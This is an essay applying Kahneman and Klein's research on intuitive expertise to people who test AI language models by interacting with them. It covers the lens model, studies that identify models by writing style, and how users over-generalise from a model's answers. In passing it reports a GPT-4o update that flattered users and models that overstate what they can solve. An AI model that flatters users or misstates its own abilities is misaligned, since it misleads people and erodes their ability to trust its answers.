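# Intuitive Expertise in Testing AI Models: The Kahneman–Klein Conditions Applied

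## The Kahneman–Klein conditions and the work of an AI model tester

Intuitive expertise is the ability to judge a situation well at a glance, without deliberate reasoning and often without being able to explain the judgment. Some experienced firefighters and nurses have it. Stockbrokers and clinical psychologists have often felt equally sure of themselves at tasks where researchers found little skill. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who began with opposing views of expert intuition, examined this difference in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009). They concluded that an expert's intuition deserves trust if the environment offers reliable cues and the expert has had enough practice, with good enough feedback, to learn them. The expert's confidence cannot replace either condition.

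Companies that build AI language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, rely on this sort of intuition. Before a launch, experienced employees spend time using the new model and report their impressions. Contractors, outside evaluators and many ordinary users do similar work. Here, a tester is anyone who judges a model by interacting with it, and a verdict is the resulting judgement, such as "this version flatters users" or "this version is fit to launch". How much to trust a verdict depends on whether judging a model is more like a firefighter judging a fire or an investor picking a stock.

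### Two traditions and a joint paper

Klein's tradition, naturalistic decision making, studies experienced people doing their jobs, usually under time pressure. It grew out of research on chess. Adriaan de Groot found that grandmasters spotted the promising moves quickly, whereas mediocre players often never considered the best ones. William Chase and Herbert Simon later attributed this difference to perception. They estimated that a master has memorised 50,000 to 100,000 board patterns and so recognises a good move without calculating every line. Strong players take about ten years to learn these patterns.

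In the 1980s Klein and two colleagues looked for something similar among the commanders of fire crews. Commanders have no time to compare a long list of options, so the researchers expected them to consider only two. Most came up with only one. The commander recognised the kind of fire, thought of a plan that suited it and imagined carrying it out. If the plan worked in imagination, the commander gave the order; if it didn't, the commander altered it or turned to the next most plausible plan. Klein's group called this recognition-primed decision making, and researchers later found it in military command and on offshore oil installations.

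A case from the same tradition, which bears closely on model testing, shows that a judge may have a good cue and be unable to name it. Nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit could tell that an infant was developing a life-threatening infection before the blood test came back positive, but at first they could not say how. Interviewers went through particular incidents with them and identified a set of cues. Some had not yet appeared in the nursing or medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. Nurses at another hospital confirmed the findings, and the researchers used them to create a course for beginners.

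Researchers in Kahneman's tradition, heuristics and biases, work mostly in the laboratory and look for the systematic errors that heuristics, or mental short cuts, produce. Their scepticism about experts goes back to a 1954 monograph by the psychologist Paul Meehl, who reviewed about 20 studies comparing forecasts by human judges, mostly clinical psychologists, with those of simple statistical formulas. The forecasts covered outcomes such as academic success and violence. The formulas were more accurate in almost every study, although they used only part of the information that the clinicians had. Meehl attributed this partly to clinicians' neglect of base rates, meaning how common an outcome is among all cases.

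Kahneman read Meehl in 1955 while serving in the Israeli army, where one of his duties was to assess candidates for officer training. After watching them in field tests and interviewing them, he felt strongly that he knew each one and how each would do in training and in combat. Figures from the officer school then showed that the assessments had almost no predictive value, but he still felt that he knew the candidates. He called this the illusion of validity, meaning strong confidence in a judgement that has little or no accuracy.

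A 1970 study by Lewis Goldberg points to a less obvious weakness, inconsistency. Goldberg had 29 clinicians classify patients as psychotic or neurotic from personality test profiles, then built a statistical model of each clinician from that clinician's past judgements. On new cases the model was almost always more accurate than the clinician, even though it had no extra information. Kahneman and Klein see only one plausible explanation, which is that people judge the same file differently on different occasions and are considerably less accurate as a result.

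Kahneman and Klein began their joint project expecting to disagree on many points. Each accepted that the other's examples were real, and they wanted to find the boundary between true intuitive skill and overconfident impressions. They ended up agreeing on most of what they discussed and subtitled their article "A Failure to Disagree". Their remaining differences were, by their own account, more emotional than intellectual. Kahneman enjoys seeing overconfident pseudo-experts get their comeuppance, and Klein enjoys stories where bureaucratic procedure fails.

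One difference between the schools that has practical consequences is the standard they use to judge experts. Researchers in Klein's tradition compare an expert with the best practitioners in the field, whereas those in Kahneman's prefer to compare the expert with the best possible formula using the same information. Both assessments of the same person can be correct, because an experienced clinician may do better than novices but worse than a linear equation. Evidence that veteran AI testers outperform newcomers would therefore not show whether they outperform an automated test.

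### Intuition as recognition

Kahneman and Klein both accept Simon's 1992 definition of intuition. A cue in the situation leads the expert to something stored in memory, and that memory supplies the answer. "Intuition is nothing more and nothing less than recognition," Simon wrote. A cue is any observable feature, such as a tired voice on the telephone or a turn of phrase in a model's output, from which a person infers something not directly observed.

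This definition removes the mystery from intuition. When the nurse sees that an infant is gravely ill, she is doing what a small child does when recognizing that an animal is a dog, not a cat. The child cannot say what the cues are, but they exist, and an investigator could in principle specify them.

It also gives the conditions under which intuition can be skilled. Recognition is possible only if the situation contains a cue that reliably goes with the answer and the judge has learned the connection from experience. Without these conditions, Kahneman and Klein attribute a correct intuition to luck.

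### Validity and practice

Kahneman and Klein call an environment valid to the extent that the cues people can observe are stably related to the outcomes they are trying to judge. A building very probably gives some sign before it collapses in a fire, and an infant some sign before an infection becomes obvious. By contrast, if public information could predict how a stock would do, traders would already have acted on it and the price would reflect it, so even a trader with a long career has almost nothing on which to base a hunch about the stock. Kahneman and Klein say much the same of long-range political forecasting, where Philip Tetlock found that highly educated specialists did no better than untrained newspaper readers. That the specialists failed so consistently suggests to them that the problem is the task.

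A high-validity environment can still involve plenty of uncertainty. Poker is an example, because a good player learns to recognise favourable bets even though many of them lose. Likewise, the randomness in a language model's replies does not by itself rule out skilled judgement.

Practice matters because a valid cue is useless to someone who has not learned it. Kahneman and Klein's conditions include prolonged practice and feedback that is "both rapid and unequivocal". For a tester, the most important kind is outcome feedback, which shows whether a particular verdict was right. Skills vary enormously in how much practice they take. One estimate for chess mastery is 10,000 hours, while a child learns to tell dogs from cats without thousands of examples. Talent also matters, as does the range of situations a person has encountered. A fire crew with long experience of ordinary buildings may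 never have had the chance to learn how a skyscraper burns after unexpected damage to the heat shielding of its structural supports.

Later reviewers have kept to this analysis. Larrick and Feiler (2015), in *Expertise in Decision Making*, describe a clear consensus since the 1990s that expertise in judgement exists but develops only under specifiable conditions. Their main example is the weather forecaster, who makes a prediction every day from cues such as barometric pressure and learns within 24 hours whether it rained. When forecasters in one classic study gave a 90% chance of rain, it rained on 90% of those occasions. Such close agreement between confidence and accuracy, called calibration, is unusual. In ordinary studies of prediction, people who say they are 90% sure are typically right about 70% of the time. Political pundits and clinical psychologists predict outcomes that are harder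 to predict than the weather, get slower and less clear feedback, and do only marginally better than novices.

Larrick and Feiler use stocks to show that whether a task is predictable can depend on how it is worded, a point that applies readily to other work. A financial analyst can estimate what a company's stock should be worth, because earnings and the prevailing price-to-earnings ratio largely determine it. The same analyst, with the same knowledge, cannot reliably forecast how the price will change. Two questions may sound similar even though one can be answered with skill and the other only by luck, and the analyst's experience may not reveal the difference.

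### When feedback teaches the wrong lesson

Practice can also make judgement worse. The standard example comes from the medical writer Lewis Thomas and is retold by the psychologist Robin Hogarth. Early in the twentieth century, a physician in a New York hospital had a reputation for spotting typhoid fever in its first stages. The physician believed that the disease could be detected from the tongue, and felt patients' tongues before predicting who would fall ill. The predictions came true because the physician did not wash between patients and was spreading typhoid by hand, so each success strengthened a mistaken intuition.

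Hogarth introduced the term "wicked environment" for settings like this ward. Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer (2015), in *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments*, define it broadly, as one in which feedback is poor, misleading or missing. In a kind environment, feedback is accurate and plentiful and connects outcomes directly to the judgements behind them. Kahneman and Klein call an environment wicked only when its feedback is misleading. Their narrower sense is more useful here, because a tester who gets no feedback on a verdict is in a different position from one who gets false feedback.

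Hogarth and colleagues explain how experience misleads by comparing the setting in which a person learns with the setting in which they later apply the lesson. For example, a personnel manager might select job applicants by test score. If the company hires only high scorers, the manager never finds out how the low scorers would have done. If the new recruits get excellent mentors, they perform well whatever their scores, and the manager wrongly credits the test. If the local university lowers its admission standards without the manager knowing, what the manager correctly learned from past applicants no longer applies to new ones. Random noise slows learning, but these mismatches are systematic, so a larger sample may not correct them.

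Emergency medicine has several such faults. Larrick and Feiler write that emergency physicians see the immediate result of a quick decision but seldom its long-term consequences. Later treatment and the patient's own behaviour make the feedback they do receive harder to interpret, and the patients who come back are a biased sample of those who left.

Environments that change over time are harder to classify. To Hogarth and colleagues, they seem wicked because yesterday's lessons may not hold today, but they can be kind if people can learn the pattern of change. People learn the seasons from experience, for example. When a maker keeps changing its product, how well people can learn to judge it from experience depends largely on whether the changes follow a pattern.

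### Confidence and the edges of skill

People can have intuitions about a task even when they have no skill at it. Suppose someone hears that Julie, who is about to graduate, read fluently at the age of four, and has to guess her grade average. Most people report that a figure comes to mind at once, and it is about as impressive as her early reading. The correlation between early reading and later grades is far too weak to support that guess. The heuristics and biases account explains this as attribute substitution, in which a person answers an easier question (how remarkable was her reading?) and uses that answer for the harder one. A tester who finds a model's prose fluent and then feels that the model reasons well could be making the same substitution.

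Kahneman and Klein hold that intuitions based on skill feel the same as those based on mental shortcuts. They also hold that confidence depends largely on whether the evidence is consistent, and much less on how good it is, so weak, repetitive evidence that all points one way makes a judge very confident. They advise assessing an intuition by the judge's environment and history of learning its rules, rather than by how the intuition feels.

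Weather forecasters' stated confidence is an excellent guide to their accuracy because they get daily feedback on their probabilities as well as their predictions. They are therefore better read as support for the argument than as a counterexample. When a judge has not had that feedback, we don't know how often they are right when they say they are "90% sure".

Kahneman and Klein also believe that professionals usually have real skill at some tasks of their profession and none at others, which they call fractionated expertise. Auditors may be expert with hard figures such as accounts receivable but much weaker at spotting signs of fraud. Weather forecasters predict temperature better than hail. The danger is that success at one task makes people confident at another where they lack skill. Finance professionals and intelligence analysts often get ample feedback on their short-term judgements,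 which rightly gives them confidence in those judgements, but the feedback on their long-term failures is late, sparse and ambiguous.

Klein's experience left him less worried than Kahneman that professionals would overstep their competence. The engineers, logistics specialists and weather forecasters he had studied tended to refuse questions outside their competence and to name someone better qualified. But those professions have standard methods, clear feedback and direct consequences for error, and these conditions may teach people where their competence ends. Kahneman and Klein conclude that both professionals and observers have difficulty identifying the boundaries of true expertise.

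### Which tasks suit experts

*Competence in experts* (Shanteau, 1992) already contained much of this. Shanteau tried to explain why judgement researchers had found experts biased while cognitive scientists had found them superior to novices in nearly every respect. He argued that the two groups had studied different occupations. Judgement researchers had looked mainly at fields concerned with behaviour, such as clinical psychology, and cognitive scientists at static ones, such as physics. In his theory, competence depends on knowledge of the field, certain psychological traits, cognitive skills, good decision strategies and a task with suitable characteristics. He thought researchers had paid too little attention to the task.

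Shanteau's review credited livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots, chess masters, accountants and grain inspectors, among others, with real expertise. Stockbrokers, psychiatrists, court judges, personnel selectors and college admissions officers did badly. Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both lists, which is where Kahneman and Klein got the evidence for fractionated expertise. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, condensed the task features from this line of work into ten contrasts:

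| Experts tend to do well when | Experts tend to do badly when |
|---|---|
| what they judge stays the same | what they judge changes |
| the decision is about things | the decision is about behaviour |
| experts agree on what they are looking at | experts disagree on it |
| the problem is fairly predictable | the problem is less predictable |
| people expect some errors | people expect few errors |
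| the task comes round again and again | each case is unique |
| feedback arrives | no feedback arrives |
| objective analysis is possible | only subjective analysis is possible |
| the problem breaks into parts | the problem does not break up |
| decision aids are common | decision aids are rare |

Armstrong and Sotala drew up the list to examine forecasts of when human-level AI would arrive. They found that experts' forecasts contradicted one another and looked just like those of non-experts, as one would expect of a task with hardly any feedback. Judging an existing model is a more promising task for expertise. Two of the ten features are still unfavourable, because the tester judges behaviour and that behaviour changes from version to version. But the tester can repeat a trial hundreds of times in an afternoon and break a large question into small ones. Armstrong and Sotala note that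 individual experts can make their own work more favourable to expertise by decomposing a problem or by training on related tasks that do give feedback.

The last row of the table concerns when a formula should replace the expert. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies, most of them in clinical psychology and medicine. Mechanical judgement was more accurate in 63 studies and human judgement in 8, with no difference in the other 65. They do not conclude that people are inept. In their view, formulas do better in two quite different circumstances. Formulas detect faint regularities and apply them consistently when cues are weak, and they avoid occasional lapses of attention when cues are nearly perfect. People usually find cues that are simple and valid when feedback is quick.

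A formula also requires an adequate list of variables, a measurable criterion, a body of similar cases, a benefit that justifies the expense, and conditions stable enough that it will not soon become obsolete. An automated test of an AI model has to meet much the same requirements. A test of arithmetic meets them easily. But there is no list of variables for a fault that nobody has thought of yet, which is the usual argument for having people try the model as well.

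### What testers do

A language model generates its reply one token at a time, choosing each partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different replies. Developers also retrain their models between versions, and a new version may behave differently from the one a tester knows, even if it has the same name.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes both the retraining and the testing unusually plainly. The company published it days after withdrawing a GPT-4o update that had made the model flatter its users. In the preceding year, it had released five major GPT-4o updates focused on personality and helpfulness, each with a new round of training. In the last stage of such a round, the model writes answers to prompts, a set of reward signals rates them, and training makes highly rated answers more likely. The signals cover, among other things, whether an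 answer is correct, safe and liked by users. Engineers often try many small adjustments separately and then combine them, so a tester sees all their effects at once.

A candidate version then goes through several kinds of review. Automated evaluations use fixed sets of questions to test its mathematics, coding, personality and general usefulness. Safety evaluations can block a launch, and for the most advanced models "red teams" try to provoke harmful behaviour. In an A/B test, the company gives the new version to a small number of users and looks at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use.

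OpenAI also runs spot checks, known informally there as vibe checks. Internal experts "spend significant time interacting with each new model before launch" to catch problems that the automated evaluations and A/B tests might miss. They judge whether the replies feel helpful and respectful and whether they fit the Model Spec, the company's written statement of how its models should behave. These experts are experienced model behaviour designers who have absorbed the Model Spec, and the company acknowledges that their work involves taste. In the 2009 paper's terms, they are seasoned professionals who rely on recognition. Their hours with earlier models count as practice to the extent that the experts learned which of their impressions were right.

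Outside the companies, informal testing is widespread among people who work with AI models. In *From Feelings to Metrics*, Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2026) surveyed 51 volunteers about vibe-testing, their term for informally evaluating a model by interacting with it directly, using one's own prompts or tasks. 82% said they had done it, 14% were not sure and 4% said no. The volunteers came through social media posts aimed at a technical audience. Nearly half described themselves as AI or machine learning experts and nearly half as otherwise technical, and 92% used AI tools every day. The 82% figure therefore describes enthusiasts and professionals, and the figure for the general public may be quite different.

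The answers show a practice with little fixed procedure:

- For material, 74% of those who answered used tasks from their own work, and 65% compared the outputs of different models.
- Only 39% ran the same prompt more than once to see whether the result was stable, although a single reply is one draw from many possible ones.
- About half improvised their prompts each time. One in ten had a consistent set, and 18% had a single favourite prompt that they always used to size up a new model quickly.
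- Asked what mattered most in a reply, 92% chose correctness, 59% clarity and structure, 41% fit with their own work, and 33% tone or style.

Of those who answered the question, 86% had at some time met a model that felt significantly better or worse than its scores on benchmarks, the standard tests on which developers publish results, had suggested. This does not prove that the testers had noticed something real, because nobody checked their impressions. The question also asked only whether such a thing had ever happened. When the same survey asked how closely impressions matched benchmark results in general, half of the answers were a 5 or a 6 on a scale of 1 to 7. A feeling that departs from a score may come from a cue that the benchmark misses, from an unlucky sample of replies, or from a task that suits one model's style. Itzhak and colleagues studied how people test and did not try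 to measure how well they do it. The volunteers rated vibe-testing as valuable, but by the argument of the 2009 paper, that rating is weak evidence of its accuracy.

### Four kinds of verdict

If expertise is usually fractionated, asking whether testers in general have good intuition is as unhelpful as asking whether auditors do. Much depends on what the tester is claiming. "Fit to launch" combines several claims, and "it flatters users" may start as a remark about tone and end as a warning of harm. Four kinds of verdict differ in where the tester can find cues and in what would show the verdict to be right or wrong.

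- Verdicts of style and identity are about how the text reads or where it came from: this reply is wordier than the last version's, a machine wrote this essay, these two answers came from the same model. The evidence is on the page, often in every paragraph of it. Questions of origin have a definite answer that somebody can look up, and counting will settle a question such as wordiness.

- Verdicts of correctness on one task are about a single piece of output. The program runs or it crashes; the quotation is in the cited book or it isn't. A tester can often find out within minutes, provided that the task has a checkable answer and that the tester takes the trouble to check it.

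- Verdicts of general capability or usefulness reach past the replies that the tester has seen, to tasks not yet tried and often to other users. "This model is the better programmer" is one. They depend on the sample of tasks, and also on whose needs the tester has in mind. Itzhak and colleagues illustrated this with an experiment in which language models acted as judges on behalf of imaginary users. With standard coding prompts and a beginner in view, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 won 3% of its comparisons with the company's much smaller GPT-OSS-20B. After the researchers rewrote the same problems as that beginner might have put them, it won 77%. The size of the swing calls for caution, since a small check against human judges was inconclusive for the rewritten prompts. Still, a tester who names the better model without saying for whom has left out part of the verdict.

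- Verdicts of rare or harmful behaviour are about what a model does seldom, or does only with certain people or under certain pressures. It may encourage a delusion, for example, or help with a crime. Here the tester's own sample is the main obstacle. If a fault turns up in one ordinary conversation out of 10,000, a tester who holds 500 such conversations has about a 5% chance of seeing it even once, and would need roughly 30,000 for a 95% chance. Testers can improve those odds by going after the fault deliberately, as red teams do, if they have some idea of what to look for. A clean record over a few hundred ordinary conversations is what one would expect from a model without the fault, and very nearly as much what one would expect from a model with it.

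## Whether language models give testers reliable cues

As in poker, chance in a language model's replies leaves room for skill, but it means a tester needs more observations. Suppose one model gets 70% of a certain kind of question right and another gets 60%. A tester who puts 20 such questions to each will see the better model score higher only about 69% of the time. With 200 questions each, the figure rises to about 98%.

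### The lens model

Psychologists use Egon Brunswik's lens model to separate how predictable an environment is from how well a person judges it. In the model, a person cannot observe the outcome directly and has to infer it from cues. *Brunswik's fundamental principle explained* (Scholten, Schumacher and Kelber, 2026) gives the example of a tourist in Manhattan who guesses the heights of skyscrapers. The tourist can count floors, compare a building with its neighbours or think of the building back home. After each guess, a guide gives the true height.

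A researcher can fit two linear formulas to the same cues, one predicting the true heights and the other predicting the tourist's guesses. The lens model equation relates the tourist's accuracy to these two formulas:

r = G·Re·Rs + C·√(1 − Re²)·√(1 − Rs²)

- r is achievement, the correlation between the person's judgements and the actual outcomes.
- Re is environmental predictability, the multiple correlation between the cues and the outcome. It measures how well the best linear formula could do with those cues.
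- Rs is consistency, the multiple correlation between the cues and the person's judgements. It is close to 1 for someone who always weighs the cues in the same way.
- G is matching, the correlation between the predictions of the two formulas. It is high when the person gives each cue about the weight it deserves.
- C is the correlation between what the two formulas leave unexplained. It picks up valid information that the person uses but the formulas miss, such as a cue that nobody listed.

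If C is 0, the second half of the equation disappears. The judgements of a tester with G = 0.9 and Rs = 0.8 then correlate 0.65 with the truth when Re is 0.9, but only 0.22 when Re is 0.3, although the tester knows the cues just as well and applies them just as consistently. Even a flawless tester, with G and Rs both equal to 1, could not get above 0.3 when Re is 0.3.

Accuracy can exceed the limit set by Re only through C, for example when a nurse relies on a sign missing from the researcher's list. In practice, C rarely adds much. *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making* (Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann, 2013) cites an average C of 0.08, which would raise the tester's 0.22 to about 0.26.

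Kaufmann and colleagues pooled 31 studies covering 49 judgement tasks. Achievement averaged 0.39. Re averaged 0.73, G 0.63 and Rs 0.77, so all three limited the typical judge's accuracy. Achievement varied widely between tasks. Day-ahead temperature forecasts correlated 0.96 with the actual temperatures, while psychologists' and case managers' forecasts of which prison inmates would turn violent correlated −0.01 with what happened.

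That last figure may reflect the inmates' unpredictability, even though the averages for expert judges in psychology, an Re of 0.80 and a G of only 0.17, suggest that good cues were available and the experts misused them. The Re may be inflated. Three of those four studies concerned violence, and they used 17 to 19 cues with no more than 40 cases. An ordinary regression with 19 cues and 40 cases produces a multiple correlation of about 0.7 from pure noise, so the true predictability may have been far lower. A tester who looks back over thirty conversations for signs that might have predicted the bad ones also risks finding a pattern that isn't there.

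The equation also treats a judge's habits as fixed. Scholten and colleagues criticise this because people change how much weight they give to cues as they gain experience. In the learning experiments they review, beginners tend at first to follow the most noticeable cues, whether or not those are valid.

### Style as a fingerprint

Researchers can estimate predictability almost directly for questions of style and origin. They train a classifier, a program that sorts texts into categories, to identify which language model wrote a text. The classifier corresponds to the best formula in the lens model. If it succeeds, the text must contain valid cues, and its accuracy is a minimum estimate of how well those cues predict the source.

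For *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) gave the same prompts to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. They trained a neural network on 10,000 replies from each model and tested it on new ones. It identified the right model 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Some differences are easy to describe, such as GPT-4o's tendency to explain in detail and Claude's to answer more briefly and directly. But most of the signal was in the choice of words, since accuracy hardly fell when the researchers shuffled the words of each reply into random order.

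In the same experiments, Sun and colleagues tried to tell apart replies that a single model had produced under different methods of random sampling. For pairs of methods, accuracy was between 50% and 60%, barely better than chance. A model's habits of wording therefore appear in its replies regardless of the random draw.

More recent models can also be identified from their replies. In *Every Model Leaves a Trace*, Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026) took one model from each of eight families, including Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-4.1 and a version of DeepSeek-V4, and collected their replies to 799 prompts. A fairly simple statistical classifier identified the source of 81% of the replies, compared with 12.5% expected from guessing. Sun and colleagues reported higher accuracy, but this classifier had more models to tell apart and far less training text, so the lower figure does not show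 that models are becoming more alike.

Modarres and colleagues then removed cues step by step to see which ones mattered. They cut off the beginnings and ends of replies, then stripped out the formatting, and finally the capitals, punctuation and emojis. A classifier that used only length, layout, punctuation and repetition fell from 52% to 26%. One that used only words and short strings of letters fell from 80% to 68%. When another language model paraphrased every reply in full and the researchers stripped the result in the same way, a classifier with all the cues still reached 56%. Vocabulary is therefore a more durable cue than the headings and bullet points that a tester is likely to notice first.

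Models from the same family are harder to tell apart. Sun and colleagues' classifier was 59.8% accurate among four sizes of Qwen2.5, where guessing gives 25%. Modarres and colleagues distinguished pairs of Llama models with 61% to 72% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. Accuracy was 66% for Llama 3.1 and Llama 3.3 at the same size, the pair most like an ordinary update. One reply is therefore poor evidence that a company has changed its model. Many replies are better evidence. At 66% accuracy per reply, a majority vote over 25 replies would be right about 95% of the time if the classifier's errors were independent. They probably aren't fully independent, so the real figure would be lower.

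A tester can also choose prompts that reveal the differences between models. *System Attribution in LLM Brand Recommendations* (2026) cites an earlier tool, LLMmap, that distinguishes 42 model versions with over 95% accuracy after eight specially designed exchanges.

None of this shows that people have learned the cues. Sun and colleagues' classifier kept improving until it had seen about 10,000 examples, and with ten examples it identified the correct model out of four only 40% of the time. Few testers read thousands of replies labelled by source. A fingerprint also identifies only the source of a text, so a tester can recognise a model's style at once without knowing whether its answer is right.

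### Fluency and confidence

People can misjudge whether a model has done a single task correctly when they don't check its answer. *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes an "illusion of veracity" in which answers seem more accurate than they are. People routinely treat fluency and confidence as signs of credibility, and language models are often fluent and confident when they are wrong.

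In lens model terms, a cue that never varies cannot correlate with anything. A student who hasn't read the book may hesitate or talk vaguely, and an examiner can learn to notice this. But if a model writes equally polished paragraphs about real and invented court cases, a tester can't use the polish to tell them apart. Beginners would still be expected to rely on it, because it is the most prominent feature of the text.

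Asking a model how sure it is may help, but only to a limited extent. The models tested in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) were overconfident about which tasks they could solve, even partway through multi-step tasks. Some, particularly Claude models, became substantially less overconfident when given a record of their own earlier successes and failures, but all remained overconfident. Newer and more capable models were not consistently better.

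A model's stated confidence can be a useful cue even if the model is overconfident. If its stated confidence were 95% on tasks it usually solved and 80% on tasks it usually failed, a tester could learn to treat 80% as a warning. But the tester would have to check many answers to discover this pattern, and the right adjustment might differ for the next model.

### From one answer to the next

Testers who judge a model's general capability are generalising from the answers they have seen. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) study this step as the human generalisation function, which maps how a model answered one question to a person's belief about whether it will answer a different question correctly.

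The researchers measured it with an online survey. A participant estimated the chance that a language model would get a question right, saw how a model had answered another question, and could then revise the estimate. The researchers did not say which model it was. They collected 18,972 of these judgements on questions from 79 benchmark tasks, in subjects including mathematics, law and logic puzzles.

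People did not revise their estimates for most randomly chosen pairs of questions, so the researchers had to search for pairs that would change someone's mind. The predicted chance of a revision was higher after a wrong answer (46%) than after a right one (32%). The revisions could also be predicted. Given one pair that changed people's beliefs and one that didn't, a small language model trained on the survey could identify the pair that did about 81% of the time.

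People's expectations therefore followed a pattern, but they were often wrong. Llama-2 70B, one of the models in the study, correctly tracked the players' positions in a puzzle about a football match but failed a puzzle with nearly the same wording. It also worked out an economic quantity but failed at basic arithmetic. In both cases, participants who saw the correct answer became more confident that the model would get the other question right.

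Mistakes of this kind can make a better model worse in use. On a fixed test, the average score is Σ p(x)·t(x), where p(x) is the share of question x in the test and t(x) is 1 if the model answers it correctly and 0 if not. A model that can answer every question another model can, and some it can't, never scores lower. In real use, however, people choose the questions, so p(x) is replaced by h(x|f), the share of question x among those that people bring to model f. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can do only arithmetic and another that can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. Users who understand the first model's limits ask it only for arithmetic, and it is always right. If they see that the second model can do multivariable calculus and so bring it all three kinds of problem in equal numbers, it is wrong a third of the time.

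Vafa and colleagues looked for this effect in eight real models. They scored the models using their forecasts of people's beliefs, and varied how heavily misplaced trust counted. GPT-4 scored highest for a user willing to rely on a model when at least 50% sure of it (0.569, against 0.466 for the much smaller Alpaca), but lowest for a user who required 99%. Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can give people false confidence.

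The evidence for that reversal is weak. At the 99% threshold, all eight scores lay between 0.379 and 0.392, and the calculation relied on predicted beliefs and 500 sampled pairs of questions. Because misplaced trust is weighted so heavily, the score depends almost entirely on how much people doubted that the model would correctly answer the questions it went on to fail. The stronger finding is that people trusted every model too much on these questions, giving each roughly a 60% chance of success on average. All eight models are now several generations old, so their particular failures are out of date, but the survey measured people's habits, which change more slowly.

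Those habits seem to come from judging other people. According to a review of this research in *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025), people are good at predicting a person's performance on one task from their performance on another, but poor at doing the same for a language model. The review also cites experiments by Dreyfuss and Raux in which people assumed that what is hard for humans is hard for a model. In the lens model, this is a low G, because people give the cues weights that suit humans and not machines. Re is not necessarily low too, because a model's failures could have a pattern that people would learn with the right experience.

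### Which error patterns people can learn

Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond Accuracy*, tested this with a game in which they controlled the pattern. Online workers watched objects pass along an assembly line and decided whether each was defective. An imaginary AI system called Marvin gave a recommendation. The worker could accept it, gaining 4 cents if Marvin was right and losing 16 if Marvin was wrong, or could press a button to get the correct answer for no reward. The researchers decided at random which objects were defective, so knowledge of the objects didn't help, and workers could earn money only by learning when Marvin made mistakes.

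Workers did learn to recognise when Marvin would fail. In one game, Marvin failed on every small circle and on nothing else. One worker first learned to distrust small red circles, then lost money on small blue ones, and after about 45 rounds worked out that colour was irrelevant. Teams earned more when one combination of features described all of Marvin's errors than when it took two, and they generally earned less when the objects had more features.

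Noise also affected learning. When Marvin was always right outside the pattern and failed on 85% of the objects inside it, the share of workers who made the best choice rose over time. When Marvin also failed on 15% of the objects outside the pattern, that share stayed near 50%, with hardly any sign of learning.

That last result may exaggerate the difficulty. When Marvin is wrong 15% of the time, accepting its advice brings an average gain of only 1 cent (0.85 × 4 − 0.15 × 16), compared with 4 cents when it is always right. Workers who avoided the risk gave up very little, so their choices may reflect the pay as much as what they had learned. On the other hand, the researchers discarded the lowest-scoring quarter of workers, which makes the results look better. Even so, the conditions were much easier than a tester's. Workers dealt with a few visible features and one fixed rule, and they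 gained or lost money immediately after every decision.

People can use such knowledge in practice. *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (2021) describes a strategy game in which researchers gave an AI system hidden rules for failing. Under one rule, it stopped attacking if an enemy was in the bottom left of the map and the player had an odd number of marines. Players who understood the rule could draw the enemy out of that corner and keep using the system. The researchers suggest that a simpler and more consistent system may be the better partner even if it is less capable.

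A language model's failures are unlikely to fit a two-part rule, and the relevant features of a prompt are not as plainly visible as shape and colour. It is hard to say how far the results apply to language models. *Navigating AI Errors* (July 2026) noted that little research had yet compared the effects of different patterns of AI error.

### Cues that expire

What a tester has learned about one model may not hold for the next. In related experiments, Bansal and colleagues replaced the AI system with a more accurate one partway through. If the new system made mistakes where users had learned to trust the old one, the joint performance of user and AI could fall. They measure this problem by backward compatibility, the percentage of cases the old version got right that the new version also gets right.

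A more accurate model can lead experienced users to accept more wrong answers. In a hypothetical set of 100 cases, an old version gets 80 right, and an experienced user knows exactly which 20 to check. The new version gets 90 right, but these include only 72 of the original 80, a compatibility of 90%. The user still checks the same 20 cases and so accepts eight wrong answers. A newcomer who checked everything would avoid this mistake. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019) therefore treats an update as something that has to fit the expectations users have already formed.

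Language models change often. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, which would have given a tester about ten weeks to learn each version's weaknesses from whatever feedback was available. The worker in Bansal and colleagues' study needed about 45 rounds to learn one simple rule, even with immediate feedback.

Some cues last longer than others. *Your Large Language Models Are Leaving Fingerprints* (2024) found that models of the same family use parts of speech in similar proportions, whatever their size. Classifiers separate successive Llama versions with only modest accuracy, which also suggests that much of the style carries over. This is not guaranteed, however. Modarres and colleagues cite research in which models could be told apart even though their training differed only in details such as the random starting point or the order of the data.

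An update can change which problems a model solves without changing how it writes, so testers who recognize its style may wrongly assume they know its abilities. Knowledge of how models generally fail may remain more accurate after an update than knowledge of one version's weak spots, but the experiments with Marvin and its successors did not test this.

### Test sessions and real use

A cue that is valid in the test session can also lose its validity outside it. Research on nurses offers a parallel. *The effect of improving task representativeness on capturing nurses’ risk assessment judgements* compared nurses' assessments of patients described on paper with their assessments of realistic simulated patients. The nurses were less accurate with the simulated patients, so a study that used only paper cases would have overestimated their skill. They were just as consistent, but G was lower,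 meaning that their use of vital signs and symptoms matched the real risks less well.

For language models, style is again a fairly reliable cue when the prompts change. Sun and colleagues trained a classifier on replies to largely artificial prompts, then tested it on replies to prompts from two collections of real users' conversations. It identified the right model out of four about 90% of the time on one collection and 92% on the other. Modarres and colleagues' classifiers also did well across different sources of open-ended prompts, but they did much worse on tightly constrained tasks, which leave a model little room to choose its words. A tester who knows a model from its essays may therefore not recognise it from a form it has filled in.

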